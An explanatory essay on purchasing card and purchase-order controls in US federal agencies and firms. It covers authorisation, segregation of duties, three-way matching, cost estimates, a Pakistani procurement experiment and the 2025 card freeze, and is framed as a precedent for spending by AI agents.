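# Corporate purchasing card controls as a precedent for spending by AI agents

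## What is a purchasing card, and why does delegated spending need controls?

A purchasing card is a charge card that an employer issues to an employee for small work purchases. The employee uses it like a personal credit card, but the employer pays the bill. Typical purchases are cheap and frequent, such as printer paper, hand tools, postage, a software subscription or a spare part. *Using Purchasing Cards to Streamline the Purchasing Process*, advice from the Government Finance Officers Association (GFOA), recommends the card for these purchases as an alternative to purchase orders, petty cash and cheques.

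The United States government has run card programmes since 1989. By fiscal year 2002 its employees were charging about $15 billion a year, according to the *Audit Guide* (2003) from the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal spending for Congress. The Department of Defense had 214,000 cardholders that year and the U.S. Tax Court had one. Private firms took up the cards in the 1990s. *Charge It!* (Palmer and Ward, 1997) reports a survey of 1,314 senior financial executives in which 13% said their companies used purchasing cards and another 33% planned to within two years.

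A purchasing card lets the person who needs something also choose it, order it and commit the employer's money to it, often in a few minutes.

### A $240 purchase, step by step

Suppose a technician who maintains a federal office building needs a new water pump, and a local supplier sells one for $240. Federal procedure is a convenient example because much of it is public.

Before the technician bought anything, the agency's programme administrator opened an account with the issuing bank. The bank provides the card and pays sellers, and the agency later repays the bank. The administrator also set spending limits, say $1,000 for a single transaction and $5,000 for a month. Every seller that takes cards has a merchant category code, a four-digit number for its line of business, and the administrator can block whole categories.

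The $240 pump is a micropurchase because it falls below the micropurchase threshold, the amount under which United States agencies may buy without seeking competing quotes if the cardholder considers the price reasonable. The threshold was generally $2,500 when GAO wrote its guide, and its latest increase, recorded in the Federal Register (2025), was from $10,000 to $15,000. Construction, some services and emergency operations have different thresholds. *Effective October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment* (2025), a bulletin from the General Services Administration, which manages the government's card contracts, notes that agencies can set lower limits for their cardholders. Above the threshold, the card can still be used to pay for an order, but the agency must follow the formal process for choosing a supplier.

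GSA's *Card / Account Holders and Approving Officials Purchase Training* tells cardholders such as the technician to make sure that funds are available, compare prices and briefly record the reasons for their choice before they buy. Many agencies also want a manager's approval before each purchase.

On 3 March the technician pays. The merchant's payment processor sends the request to the card network (Visa or Mastercard, for example), which routes it to the issuing bank. The Philadelphia Fed (2013), a regional bank in the US central banking system, describes the series of automated tests that follows. These check that the card is valid, that the account is open and in good standing, and that it has enough buying power left. Anti-fraud checks also run along the route. A charge over the single or monthly limit fails at this stage, and a charge from a blocked category of seller should fail too.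 The merchant gets the answer within seconds. This whole process is called authorisation. Approval puts a hold on $240 of the account's funds, but the supplier has not yet received any money.

Next the merchant submits the charge, the network passes the record to the issuing bank, and the bank transfers the money. *Card transaction flow*, a technical guide from the bank Cross River, calls these stages presentment, clearing and settlement. The charge also posts, changing from a temporary hold to a definite entry on the technician's account. Palmer and Ward say the seller waits one or two days for the money, so the supplier has its $240 by about 5 March.

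The technician meanwhile files the itemised receipt, enters the pump in a purchase log and, where possible, gets a colleague to inspect it and sign for it. (This is a small dose of segregation of duties, the practice of giving different parts of a purchase to different people.)

The monthly statement arrives at the start of April. Agencies usually give the cardholder three to five days to match each line to a receipt, add accounting codes and mark anything that looks wrong. The statement then goes to the approving official, typically the cardholder's supervisor, who is supposed to check the receipts and log and decide whether each purchase was proper and necessary. The review can be less thorough than this. Under a Navy procedure that GAO reprinted as an example, approving officials had five days to certify the bill and were to presume every charge proper unless the cardholder reported otherwise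 in writing, though they still had to watch for blatant misuse.

The agency's billing office then gets one invoice covering all its cardholders and sends the bank one payment. U.S. Treasury's *Chapter 4500 Government Purchase Cards* directs the office to pay on time even if some cardholders' statements have not come in and no one has verified that the goods arrived. Agencies owe interest if they pay late, and they earn refunds that depend partly on how fast they pay. After paying, an agency can still dispute a charge with the bank, such as a double billing, within 90 days of the transaction.

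So by the time the supervisor sees the pump on a statement, the supplier has had the money for about a month. In an office that doesn't require advance approval, authorisation is the only outside check between the technician's decision and the supplier's payment. It checks the account, the amount and the type of seller, but not whether the building needed a pump. The agency can't simply refuse to pay for a bad choice either, because, as GSA explains, the government is liable for what an authorised cardholder charges, even if the purchase itself was unauthorised. If the item can't be returned, the agency pays and then tries to recover the money from the employee.

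### Travel cards, expense claims and virtual cards

Travel cards cover the costs of official trips. With most federal ones, the bank bills the employee, who pays and then claims the money back from the agency. Reimbursement without a company card works much the same way, except that employees pay the seller with their own money before filing an expense claim. In both cases the employer can examine the purchase before paying, and the employee has a strong reason to keep the receipt, because a rejected claim would leave them to cover the cost. The employer loses both advantages with a purchasing card, because the bank bills it directly.

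A virtual card is a card number with no physical card. GSA had an entry for a "cardless account" in a glossary from 2012 or earlier, so the basic idea is not new. Virtual cards are useful as a control because the issuer can often restrict a number to one merchant, one amount or one period. The agency could give the technician a number that works only for a single charge of up to $240 at the pump supplier. That leaves very little room for misuse, but somebody has to choose the seller and the price beforehand, which is a good part of the work the agency had delegated to the technician.

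### What the employer cannot see

Delegated spending raises what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal hands a task to an agent, who knows more about how the task is going and may have slightly different goals. Because "agent" now also means a kind of software, "delegate" is the clearer term for an employee or program that spends on the firm's behalf.

The card record gives the employer only the date, the seller and the $240 total. It doesn't show whether the technician called four suppliers or took the first search result, or whether the pump was for the office or the technician's garden pond. It also doesn't show whether another shop sold the same pump for $170, or whether the old pump only needed a $12 seal.

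The employer could find out most of this by asking around and going down to the boiler room to look. The trouble is the cost. Take some invented numbers: one purchase in fifty is bad, and a bad one wastes the whole $240. The average loss is then $4.80 per purchase, and a perfect check on every purchase is worth $4.80 each time. If the supervisor's time costs $48 an hour, that buys six minutes. More generally, a check pays for itself when

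p × L × d > c

where p is the chance that a purchase is bad, L is the loss if it is, d is the share of that loss that the check avoids or recovers, and c is the cost of the check. If the check comes late and recovers only half the money, the supervisor is down to three minutes.

This sum underestimates the value of checking in at least two ways. People may behave better if they expect checks, which lowers p even for purchases that nobody examines. GAO, for example, calls regular searches of card data an effective deterrent. Bad purchases also come in runs. GAO describes a cardholder who made 62 unauthorised transactions, for car repairs, groceries, clothing and other personal items, totalling $12,832. They averaged about $207, less than the price of the pump, but catching an early one would have been worth far more than that because it could have stopped the rest.

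The same problem now arises with AI agents, software that uses an AI model to choose and make purchases with little step-by-step direction. A firm cannot tell from the charge how carefully the agent searched or which options it passed over.

### Dishonesty, error and deception by sellers

Delegated spending can lose money for several reasons, and most controls work against only some of them. A dishonest delegate knowingly makes improper purchases and tries to hide them. An honest delegate may order the wrong part, misread a rule or miss a duplicate charge. Sellers can also deceive an honest and careful buyer, for instance by charging for work they never did. GAO found an organisation that had paid a telecommunications contractor $164,000 in 75 card transactions, all close to the micropurchase threshold, and had no documents showing what the services were or that it had received them. GAO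 referred the case for criminal investigation.

Training helps cardholders who don't know the rules, but it doesn't stop those who break them deliberately. A colleague who signs for deliveries will notice if an item never arrives, whoever is to blame, but can't tell from the box that the price was inflated. The right to dispute a charge helps when a seller bills twice, but not when the cardholder got exactly what he or she ordered. A supervisor's review can catch some problems of every kind, as long as the supervisor is honest. In one of GAO's cases, a cardholder and his supervisor together made nearly $400,000 of fraudulent purchases from companies belonging to the supervisor, his sister, friends and acquaintances. Unlike these controls, spending limits work the same way whatever the cause of a loss. They cap its size but don't prevent losses below the cap.

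Fraud by an outsider with a stolen card is a different problem, because no delegate chose to make the purchase. GAO mentions a county jail inmate who used a lost or stolen government card at local florists. The government is not liable for such charges on purchasing card accounts, but the cardholder still has to spot them on the statement and dispute them in time.

### Preventive and detective controls

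Accountants also sort controls by when they act. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the rulebook for federal managers that GAO revised in 2025, defines a preventive control as one that aims to avoid an unintended event before it occurs, and a detective control as one that aims to discover the event afterwards and correct it promptly. For purchases, the dividing line is when money moves. A single-transaction limit is preventive because the till declines any charge above it, while a search through last quarter's charges for duplicates is detective.

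The approving official's review is harder to classify. It comes after the bank has paid the seller but before the agency pays the bank, and the agency will generally owe the bank whatever the review finds. It is fairer to treat the review as a detective control, because it can only help recover money or stop the next bad purchase.

GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls first because they generally use resources most cost-efficiently. Where a preventive control would be better but isn't feasible, managers should strengthen the detective controls and make them faster. Speed matters a good deal with cards because disputes have a deadline. If someone notices on day 80 that the supplier charged for the pump twice, the agency can still dispute the charge with the bank, but by day 100 it has normally lost that right and depends on the supplier's goodwill.

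### What auditors call a bad purchase

Auditors of federal card programmes use three classes, which GAO defines by what was wrong with the purchase.

A fraudulent purchase is unauthorised and made for private gain, like the power tools one cardholder bought for his home. Fraudulent purchases also include cases where a seller deliberately bills for services it did not provide. GAO normally writes "potentially fraudulent" unless a court has convicted someone.

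An improper purchase is meant for the organisation's use, but law, regulation or policy forbids it. GAO's auditors obtained detailed hotel bills that were supposed to cover only conference rooms and audiovisual equipment, and found about $7,000 of prohibited breakfasts, lunches and snacks. Such a purchase is improper whether the cardholder forgot the rule about meals or ignored it.

A purchase is abusive when the rules allow that kind of purchase but the price or quantity is excessive or the need is doubtful. GAO's example is a cardholder who bought Bose bedside clock radios at $349 each when other models cost about $15.

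These classes need different evidence. An auditor can determine whether a purchase was improper by comparing a sufficiently detailed bill with a written rule. Establishing fraud usually requires investigating where the goods went and what the buyer or seller intended. Identifying abuse requires judgement about price and need. For example, an auditor can tell little from a $349 charge for a clock radio at an electronics shop without knowing what other clock radios cost.

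## How did firms control purchases before cards?

Before cards, a firm usually bought goods with a purchase order, a written order that commits the firm to buying a stated quantity at a stated price. Several employees handled each purchase in turn, and the firm normally paid the supplier after checking both the goods and the bill. Many firms still buy this way, particularly for large purchases.

### From requisition to payment

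Suppose a factory's maintenance workshop needs 100 air filters at about $12 each. The workshop supervisor fills in a requisition, an internal request listing the item, quantity and reason. This records the need before anyone contacts a supplier, so a buyer can't easily order things nobody asked for.

Someone in finance then checks that the workshop has $1,200 left in its budget and sets the money aside. Without this step, two people could see that the same $1,200 was available and both spend it.

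Next, a manager decides whether the workshop needs the filters, and the amount determines which manager. A firm might let supervisors approve up to $1,000 and department heads up to $10,000, and require the finance director's approval for anything larger, so the filters would go to the department head. GAO suggests that managers may want approval from more than one level for riskier purchases. The dollar limits save senior people's time for the purchases that could lose the most money, but they also give the supervisor a reason to split the order, asking for 80 filters this week and 20 the next to stay under the $1,000 limit.

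The requisition now goes to the purchasing department, where a buyer compares suppliers and negotiates the price. Because the buyer chooses the supplier, the workshop supervisor can't steer the order to a friend or to a shop that pays kickbacks. The buyer could be tempted to do the same, so firms often ask for competing quotes and keep a list of approved suppliers. The buyer then sends the purchase order, which puts the terms in writing so that the supplier can't claim later that the firm agreed to $14.

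When the filters arrive, a receiving clerk counts and inspects them and signs a receiving report. The report protects the firm from paying for missing or damaged goods. Some firms leave the quantity off the clerk's copy of the order, so that the clerk has to count the filters instead of copying the number.

The supplier sends its invoice straight to accounts payable, the department that pays bills, because the workshop or the buyer might alter it. Accounts payable records the invoice number so that it can catch a bill submitted twice. GAO lists unique invoice and order numbers among the ways to prevent duplicate payments.

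A clerk in accounts payable then compares the order, the receiving report and the invoice. This three-way match catches wrong prices, short deliveries and bills for things the firm never ordered.

Payment was the last step and needed another person's authority. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide for agencies that were redesigning their payment systems, describes the federal version. A certifying officer had to determine that the payment was legal, that money was available for that purpose, that the goods had arrived and met the order, that the right people had approved, and that the arithmetic was correct. The officer could be personally liable for mistakes. In civilian agencies, the officer couldn't issue the money. The Treasury paid the supplier, but only after the officer sent it a signed form, and it didn't see the supporting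 documents.

### Segregation of duties

Firms split this work between people, even though one trusted person could do it all more quickly, because some tasks are incompatible. Two tasks are incompatible if a person who does both can cause a loss and also hide it. Accountants usually separate four tasks: authorising a transaction, holding the goods or money (custody), recording what happened, and reconciling the records with outside evidence such as a bank statement or a stock count.

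| If one person can | and can also | that person could |
|---|---|---|
| authorise orders | receive the goods | order a laptop for home and sign that it reached the office |
| hold the stock | keep the stock records | take filters and write them off as used |
| add suppliers to the payment system | approve invoices | pay a company that doesn't exist |
| issue cheques | reconcile the bank account | write a personal cheque and mark it as explained |

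Separating duties also helps catch honest mistakes, because the second person may notice that the first typed 1,000 instead of 100. But the duties must be split between people, and splitting work between departments doesn't guarantee that. *Reengineering Work*, by the management consultant Hammer (1990), describes a typical arrangement for buying office pencils in which the purchasing department finds the supplier, negotiates the price, places the order, inspects the goods and pays the invoice. If one employee does all five, there is no segregation of duties, even though the firm has a separate purchasing department.

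Two frameworks give the standard form of the rule on segregation of duties. Companies mostly use *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013) from COSO, a committee of five accounting and auditing associations. It replaced a 1992 version and is still current. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) notes that the committee's newest guidance builds on the 2013 text. Segregation of duties falls under the tenth of the framework's 17 principles, on choosing control activities.

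Federal agencies follow *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), usually known as the Green Book, which defines preventive and detective controls. This edition took effect with fiscal year 2026, replacing the 2014 edition. State and local governments and nonprofits may adopt it too. The Green Book tells managers to consider separating authority, custody and accounting. Under both frameworks, organisations that can't separate them should design another control that reduces the same risk.

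### A three-way match with numbers

Suppose the workshop ordered 100 filters at $12.00 each. The receiving clerk counted 96, but the supplier billed for 100 at $12.50 each, a total of $1,250.

Firms usually set tolerances rather than require a perfect match, because investigating a two-cent difference costs more than two cents. This firm accepts a unit price up to 2% above the order and no difference in quantity. The 2% is realistic, since a sample policy in Microsoft's *Describe core accounts payable components*, a training page for its accounting software, uses the same figure. The software also treats any difference between the quantity billed and the quantity received as an error, according to Microsoft's *Three-way matching*.

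| | Order | Received | Invoice | Difference | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit price | $12.00 | | $12.50 | 4.2% | 2% (up to $12.24) | fails |
| Quantity | 100 | 96 | 100 | 4 | 0 | fails |

The firm clearly owes something for the 96 good filters. Holding the whole $1,250 until someone explains both differences would be cautious, but if that makes the payment late, the firm may owe interest or lose a discount. In the traditional federal process, as GAO describes it, staff adjusted the invoice to the items the agency had received and accepted. If the clerk does the same and uses the price on the order, the firm pays the supplier 96 × $12, or $1,152, straight away.

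That leaves $98 on hold. Of this, $50 is for four filters that didn't arrive, at $12.50 each, and $48 is the extra 50 cents on each of the 96 that did.

The accounts clerk has to send these queries to different people. The receiving clerk can recount the boxes, and the supplier can say whether the last four filters are on their way. If they are, the firm pays for them when they arrive, and if not, the supplier should cancel the charge with a credit note. The price query goes to the buyer, who may have agreed to an increase and forgotten to change the order. In that case, somebody with the authority to approve the purchase has to amend the order. The accounts clerk can't accept the new price, because the same person would then be both authorising and recording the bill.

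If the supplier had charged $12.20, only 1.7% over, the price would have passed and the firm would have paid an extra $19.20 for the 96 filters. It is sensible to ignore that amount once, but a supplier who learns about the tolerance can charge $12.24 every time, so it is worth checking occasionally for suppliers whose prices are repeatedly just within it.

### Two-way matching, pay-on-receipt and fast pay

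A two-way match leaves out the receiving report. Microsoft's *Set up Accounts payable invoice matching validation* defines it as a comparison of the unit price on the invoice with the unit price on the order. This check would have caught the extra 50 cents but not the four missing filters. If the supplier had billed 100 filters at the correct price, the firm would have paid $1,200 for 96 of them. Two-way matching makes more sense for purchases with no goods to count, such as a software subscription or a cleaning contract, although someone should still confirm that the cleaning was done.

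Ford stopped using invoices after comparing its accounts payable department with Mazda's. Hammer reports that in the early 1980s the department had more than 500 people in North America. Before paying a supplier, they had to match 14 items of data across the purchase order, the receiving record and the invoice, and they spent most of their time on cases where the documents disagreed. Ford hoped that better computers would let it cut the staff by about 20%, but its managers then found that Mazda had only five people doing this work. Even allowing for Mazda's smaller size, they concluded that Ford's department was five times as big as it should be.

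Ford asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices. When a delivery arrived, the receiving clerk looked it up in a database of open orders. If it matched an order, the clerk accepted the goods and the computer prepared a cheque; otherwise, the clerk sent them back. The computer had to match only the part number, the unit of measure and the supplier code. Where Ford introduced the system, it needed 75% fewer staff.

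For the air filters, this system would pay 96 × $12 = $1,152 without any queries. But it drops the invoice, the only one of the three documents that came from outside the firm. Suppose the clerk miscounts and enters 100, while an honest supplier bills for 96. A three-way match would find the mistake, but a pay-on-receipt system would overpay by $48. The supplier may not report the overpayment. GAO's *Department of Defense*, testimony from 1999, points out that defence contractors had no obligation to tell the government when it had overpaid them. Hammer says that Ford's financial information became more accurate, but his evidence is mainly the fall in headcount, and he gives no figures for wrong payments before and after the change.

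GAO was willing to accept a federal body's proposal to pay without invoices. It wanted the body to check the type and quantity of goods received against the order before paying, time payments to their due dates, and have a way to detect when a supplier had sent an invoice anyway and been paid twice.

Federal agencies also used a riskier shortcut called fast pay, paying invoices before verifying delivery. The rules in 2000 limited it to invoices of up to $25,000, to places where distance and poor communications made it impractical to wait for verification, and to suppliers with a good record who had agreed to replace anything unsatisfactory.

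One of the few measured error rates comes from fast pay. An agency's inspector general reviewed five months of fast-pay invoices and found that 10% had incorrect or missing support, including missing or inaccurate data on order forms and receiving reports, according to GAO's 2000 guide. A payment can be correct even if the receiving report is missing, so the agency did not necessarily lose money on a tenth of its invoices. The figure also comes from one agency with poor controls, so it is a weak guide to how often an ordinary three-way match fails, and it doesn't measure duplicate payments. According to the 1999 testimony, the Defense Department risked paying contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in error, but that is an estimate of exposure, not an error rate.

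The same agency wanted to save more money by verifying only a sample of its deliveries. Agencies had sampled small invoices since the 1960s, and GAO's test for whether sampling was worthwhile is a version of the calculation for the supervisor's six minutes. Sampling saves money if the cost of checking the sample plus the expected losses on unchecked invoices is less than the cost of checking every invoice.

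In an invented example, a firm has 10,000 invoices, each costs $5 to check, and each wrong invoice that goes unchecked loses the firm $40 on average. Checking them all costs $50,000. Checking 500 costs $2,500, and if 10% of the other 9,500 are wrong, the firm loses another $38,000. Sampling is cheaper, at $40,500 in total. But if the average loss is $60, the total rises to $59,500 and the firm should check every invoice. A firm therefore can't decide how much to check from the error rate alone. GAO told the agency not to use sampling if its managers considered 10% too high.

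### What defeats these controls

A three-way match tests only whether three documents agree, so people who collude can get false documents past it. Suppose 96 filters arrive, the receiving clerk signs for 100, and the supplier bills for 100 and shares the extra $48 with the clerk. All three documents agree, and the fraud took only two people, one of them outside the firm. A buyer and a supplier can also collude on the price. If the buyer puts $15 on the order in return for a kickback, the invoice will also show $15, and later checks will find no discrepancy. COSO lists collusion, including collusion with outsiders, among the limits of any control system. Groups also tend to steal more than people acting alone.

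An employee can also invent the supplier. This is easiest with services, because there are no goods to receive and the only proof of the work may be a manager's signature. The natural defence is for someone outside the purchasing process to check each new supplier's address, tax number and bank account before the first payment, and compare them with employees' details. GAO advised agencies to keep first-time suppliers out of fast pay until the agencies were satisfied that the business was sound.

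In management override, a manager uses legitimate authority to get around a control. Firms can't abolish this authority, because someone has to release an invoice when the mismatch has an innocent explanation. Microsoft's software, for instance, has a setting that lets an invoice with discrepancies through once somebody approves it. A manager can use the same approval to pay a friend's inflated bill, or can tell a junior clerk to process it. GAO says segregation of duties reduces the risk of override but can't eliminate it. Regularly sending a list of overrides to somebody who doesn't report to that manager would help.

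A small firm with two employees can't give four duties to four people. Instead, the owner usually acts as the check, and can approve new suppliers, sign the cheques and open the bank statement before the bookkeeper sees it. This can work well because owners have little reason to steal from themselves, but it depends on the owner reading the statement.

Managers in large organisations also struggle to read everything they approve. A department head who gives each of 40 daily requisitions one minute spends 40 minutes and learns very little about any of them. A second signature may not help much if each manager assumes the other one looked. GAO accepted that certifying officers could not realistically review every invoice they authorised, because there were too many, they came from too many places, and they had to be paid promptly. The officers had to rely on their staff and systems, and oversight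 moved from individual payments to the controls used to process them.

Hammer suggested asking what a manager's signature on a requisition was for, and what would happen if managers saw only requisitions above $500, or none. He described a manufacturer where cheap, routine items made up about 35% of orders and the paperwork often cost more than the goods. The company let its departments order these items directly from approved suppliers and charge them to a bank credit card. At the end of each month, the bank sent a tape of all transactions, and the company compared it with its own accounts.

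## What did purchasing cards save, and which checks did they give up?

Hammer's manufacturer put its cheap orders on a bank card because the paperwork often cost more than the goods. Several groups have since estimated the cost of such paperwork at anywhere from $3 to $200 a purchase, and many of those groups had some stake in cards.

### What does a purchase cost to process?

In an early survey funded by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and designed by the accounting professor Richard Palmer, companies that already used cards put the average cost at $91 for a traditional purchase and $15 for a card purchase (*Survey Shows How Purchase Cards Can Save Time, Money*, Journal of Accountancy, 2000).

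Palmer later ran larger surveys with Mahendra Gupta, another accounting professor. American City & County's *The State of the P-Card* describes their 2009 survey, sent to 6,774 people who ran card programmes. They got 1,915 replies, including 306 from city and county governments, which gave average costs of $111 by purchase order and $29 by card. RPMG Research, which employed a co-author of that article, ran a 2012 survey and claimed that cards were saving North American organisations $44 billion a year. The Global Treasurer's *Purchasing Cards* repeats that claim and puts the cost of the traditional process at $50 to $200, compared with less than $25 for a card.

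Other figures are much lower. APQC, which collects performance data from companies, puts the cost of processing one purchase order at about $14 to more than $54 in *How Efficient Is Your Procurement Process?* (2026). A 2015 survey of businesses by the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP) found a median cost of $3.00 for paying by cheque, twice the cost of paying by purchasing card, according to PYMNTS's *The Road To Cost Savings Is Paved With Plastic*. On the AFP's figures, a card saves about $1.50 per payment.

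The figures differ mainly because these groups measured different things. The AFP's $3 covers only the payment, which was the last step for the 100 air filters. The $91 and $111 also include the time people spend on requisitions, approvals, orders and invoices. Even one organisation's estimates can vary with the definition. APQC's *Total cost to perform the process "order materials and services"* gives a median of $55 per purchase order across 4,622 companies, which is about where the expensive end of APQC's 2026 range begins.

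A second problem is that saving time doesn't always save money. If a card frees ten minutes of a supervisor's day, the firm still pays the same salary. It gains only if the supervisor does useful work in those ten minutes, or if enough minutes add up for the firm to employ fewer people.

The 2000 survey allows a rough check on the claimed saving of $76 per invoice. Companies that spent at least $1 million a month on cards had cut an average of 18.2 employees, or one clerk for every 10,312 invoices they moved to cards. If the claim were right, moving that many invoices would save about $784,000, far more than a clerk costs. If a clerk cost $50,000 a year (an invented figure) and the invoices were a year's worth, the firm saved a little under $5 per invoice in wages. The other $71 would have to come from time that other employees got back, or from costs such as postage and storage. Some of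 that saving is surely real, but most of it wouldn't show up in the accounts.

The samples are also biased towards cards. Palmer surveyed card users in 2000, some of them customers of the card issuer Wells Fargo. The 2009 questionnaire went to customers of 19 card issuers and members of two trade associations. The people who answered it ran card programmes, so reporting no savings would have weakened the case for their own jobs. The 2009 article also sorts programmes into "best practice" and "needs improvement" by how much of their purchasing goes on cards, so a city that spent heavily on cards could be rated "best practice" even if it spent carelessly.

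### The government's own estimates

In 1993, officials working on a Clinton administration plan to streamline government estimated that the government would save $180 million a year by using cards for half of its small purchases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards* (2019). GSA later put the saving at $1.7 billion a year, or $70 for each card purchase that replaced a written purchase order. GSA's *Benefits of the Program* gives a lower total of $1.34 billion for fiscal year 2022, but the same $70 per purchase.

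The $1.34 billion figure is essentially about 19 million purchases multiplied by $70 each. This method assumes that every charge replaced a separate purchase order, but a technician who makes three trips to the hardware shop with a card might once have put everything on one order.

The $70 isn't independent evidence either. GAO's *Payment Cards* (2025) reports that GSA based its estimate partly on Palmer and Gupta's surveys, and that GAO could not validate the method. GSA representatives also told GAO that no formal analysis had quantified the programme's benefits. Thomas (2025), in *Paperwork Over Plastic*, nonetheless credits GAO with both the $70 and the $1.7 billion, which makes the figures look better supported than they are.

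Refunds from the banks are easier to count. In fiscal year 2023, agencies and other participants received $472 million after GSA's fee, or a bit more than $5 per charge on about 88 million charges of all kinds, including travel and fuel. But the banks collect fees from sellers on each card payment, and sellers may recover some of those fees through higher prices.

### The checks that cards replaced

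Cards save staff time mainly because fewer people handle each purchase. Changing only the payment method would save little more than the AFP's $1.50.

| Check | With a purchase order | With a card |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | A manager approves the request before the firm orders | Often nobody does, and a supervisor sees the charge on a later statement |
| Competing quotes | A buyer in the purchasing department compares suppliers | The cardholder chooses the seller and judges whether the price is reasonable |
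| Independent receipt | A receiving clerk counts the goods | The cardholder often takes the goods straight from the shop |
| Line-by-line matching | Accounts payable compares the order, the receiving report and the invoice | The cardholder compares a receipt with one total on the statement |

A federal employee who wanted office supplies used to send a written request to a contracting officer, who reviewed it, collected signatures and made the purchase. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress changed this in 1994 by creating the micropurchase threshold, and it also exempted purchases below the threshold from parts of the laws that favour American goods and small businesses. The change therefore removed some policy rules as well as some controls against waste.

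The last row of the table matters because a cardholder's supervisor relies on a receipt that the cardholder supplies, whereas the supplier's invoice never passed through the buyer's hands.

Firms can also lose bargaining power. A purchasing department that orders printer paper for 40 offices can ask for a discount, while 40 cardholders will probably each pay the listed price. Card data could help the firm see how much it buys from each supplier. But *Purchase Cards Cut Red Tape But Not Spending*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites GAO's finding that banks have descriptions, quantities and unit prices only if suppliers submit them. In the 2009 survey, just under 18% of cities and counties said they used card data to get better discounts.

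An organisation can use cards and still keep some of these checks, as agencies do when they want a manager to approve each purchase first, but it then loses part of the saving. Companies with low card spending told Palmer that their senior managers feared weaker cost controls. An accounts payable manager at Lucent, a telecommunications company, advised such firms not to over-control, because burdensome procedures defeat the purpose of the card.

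### How much extra loss can a card afford?

Whether the exchange is a good one depends on the size of the purchase. Suppose a purchase order costs $42 to process, a figure inside APQC's range, and a card purchase costs $15, as in the 2000 survey. The inputs are only illustrative, since they come from different samples a quarter of a century apart. The card then saves $27 per purchase, and it pays as long as

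r × V < $27

where V is the price of the purchase and r is the extra share of spending that the firm loses because the checks are weaker. Only the extra loss counts, because purchase orders let some bad purchases through too. The right-hand column below uses $5, roughly what the high-spending companies saved in clerks' wages.

| Purchase | Break-even extra loss if a card saves $27 | If it saves $5 |
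|---|---|---|
| $250 | 10.8% | 2% |
| $1,000 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| $5,000 | 0.54% | 0.1% |
| $15,000 | 0.18% | 0.03% |

On a $250 purchase, the card is cheaper than the old process unless more than a tenth of the money is wasted. But on a $5,000 purchase, the saving is lost if the supplier charges an extra $30 because nobody asked for a second quote.

Cards can therefore lose money even without theft. If comparing quotes typically cuts the price by 3%, skipping them costs $7.50 on the small purchase and $150 on the large one. Above $900, that loss exceeds the $27 saved by using the card. The federal micropurchase threshold is $15,000, and a $27 saving can't justify a threshold that high. It could still make sense if purchase orders for expensive items cost much more than $42, or if cardholders compare prices carefully anyway.

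Purchasing cards keep most of their benefit even with low limits, because most purchases are small. At least 80% of a typical American organisation's payments are under $2,500 each, but together they make up less than 5% of its spending, according to The Global Treasurer. A firm could therefore relax its checks on most payments while exposing only a small share of its money.

Cities and counties in the 2009 survey also reported losing 0.006% of card spending to misuse and policy violations, which is $392 a year for an average large city or county that spends $6.54 million. That is far below every figure in the table, but it doesn't justify putting nearly everything on cards, because administrators can report only the misuse they know about, and those who check less will know about less. The $12,832 that one federal cardholder charged without authorisation equals more than 32 years of the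 average large city's reported losses. The 0.006% also leaves out honest overpayment, which nobody would report as misuse.

### An experiment in Pakistan

The break-even calculation assumes that weaker checks mean higher losses. *The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with 600 government procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. The officers bought everyday supplies for public offices and normally needed a government auditor's approval before the supplier could be paid.

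The researchers randomly assigned officers to four groups. One group got more autonomy, which included some cash they could spend without the auditor's advance approval and, for other purchases, a fixed list of the documents the auditor could demand. Another group could earn bonuses for good purchasing, a third got both the autonomy and the bonuses, and a control group continued as before. The researchers adjusted prices for differences in the goods, so that buying worse paper for less didn't count as a saving.

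Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality. The effect was stronger where the auditor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses did little on average, though they helped where the auditor did not cause delays. This may be because even motivated officers can't get a good price if the supplier expects to wait months for someone else's signature.

In the break-even formula, r was negative for these officers, meaning that the government saved on prices as well as paperwork. This is strong evidence that an approval can cost more than it saves. It is much better evidence than the card surveys because the researchers compared similar officers and measured actual prices. It is weaker evidence about cards in a firm with quick, competent approvers, where they may remove little delay.

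The officers also remained subject to audit after spending the money. In VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary for a wider audience, the researchers argue that elaborate checks before payment probably do more harm than good in many places. They recommend giving officers more autonomy and auditing them rigorously afterwards.

### The 2025 card freeze

On 21 February 2025, the US General Services Administration (GSA) announced that it had set a $1 limit on all its cardholders' accounts and had asked the leaders of 15 other agencies to reduce their card limits and number of cards. A $1 limit makes a card useless for almost any purchase, but the agency can raise the limit again without issuing a new card.

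Five days later, President Trump ordered agencies to freeze employees' cards for 30 days as part of a cost-cutting campaign by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led. According to GSA's *Guidance on the Charge Card Freeze* (2025), the order covered purchase and travel cards but not the fleet cards used to buy fuel.

By 23 March, agencies had deactivated 298,903 cards or cut their limits to $1, according to DOGE figures in The Washington Times (2025). Only 35,493 of these were purchase cards, and the rest were travel cards. The cuts affected about 64% of the 55,587 purchase cards DOGE had reviewed by then. Agencies differed widely. The Interior Department had restricted 18,636 purchase cards, while the Department of Agriculture had kept 10,679 of its 12,488 reviewed cards.

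The order exempted disaster relief and other critical services, and agency heads could approve more exceptions in consultation with DOGE. *Elon Musk's DOGE slapped a $1 limit on government credit cards* (Ivanova, 2025) lists the military among the exempt groups. But a few days later, an Army spokesperson told the same magazine that the limit on all government purchase cards was now $1 (Ma, 2025, *DOGE's $1 card freeze hits research on lifesaving military gear*). The Army had to seek an exception to pay the genealogists who trace missing soldiers' relatives so that it can identify remains.

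*DOGE's $1 spending card limit touches everything* (Natanson, Davies and Lamothe, 2025) draws on records and interviews with more than two dozen affected employees. Food-safety scientists said they were running out of laboratory cleaning fluid, and a National Park Service employee worried about paying for rubbish collection. Researchers working on helmets and body armour normally made about 100 card purchases a week. An Environmental Protection Agency employee said that divisions had begun bartering for supplies. Most of these people spoke anonymously, and reporters look for the worst cases, so the accounts show that the limit disrupted work but not how much.

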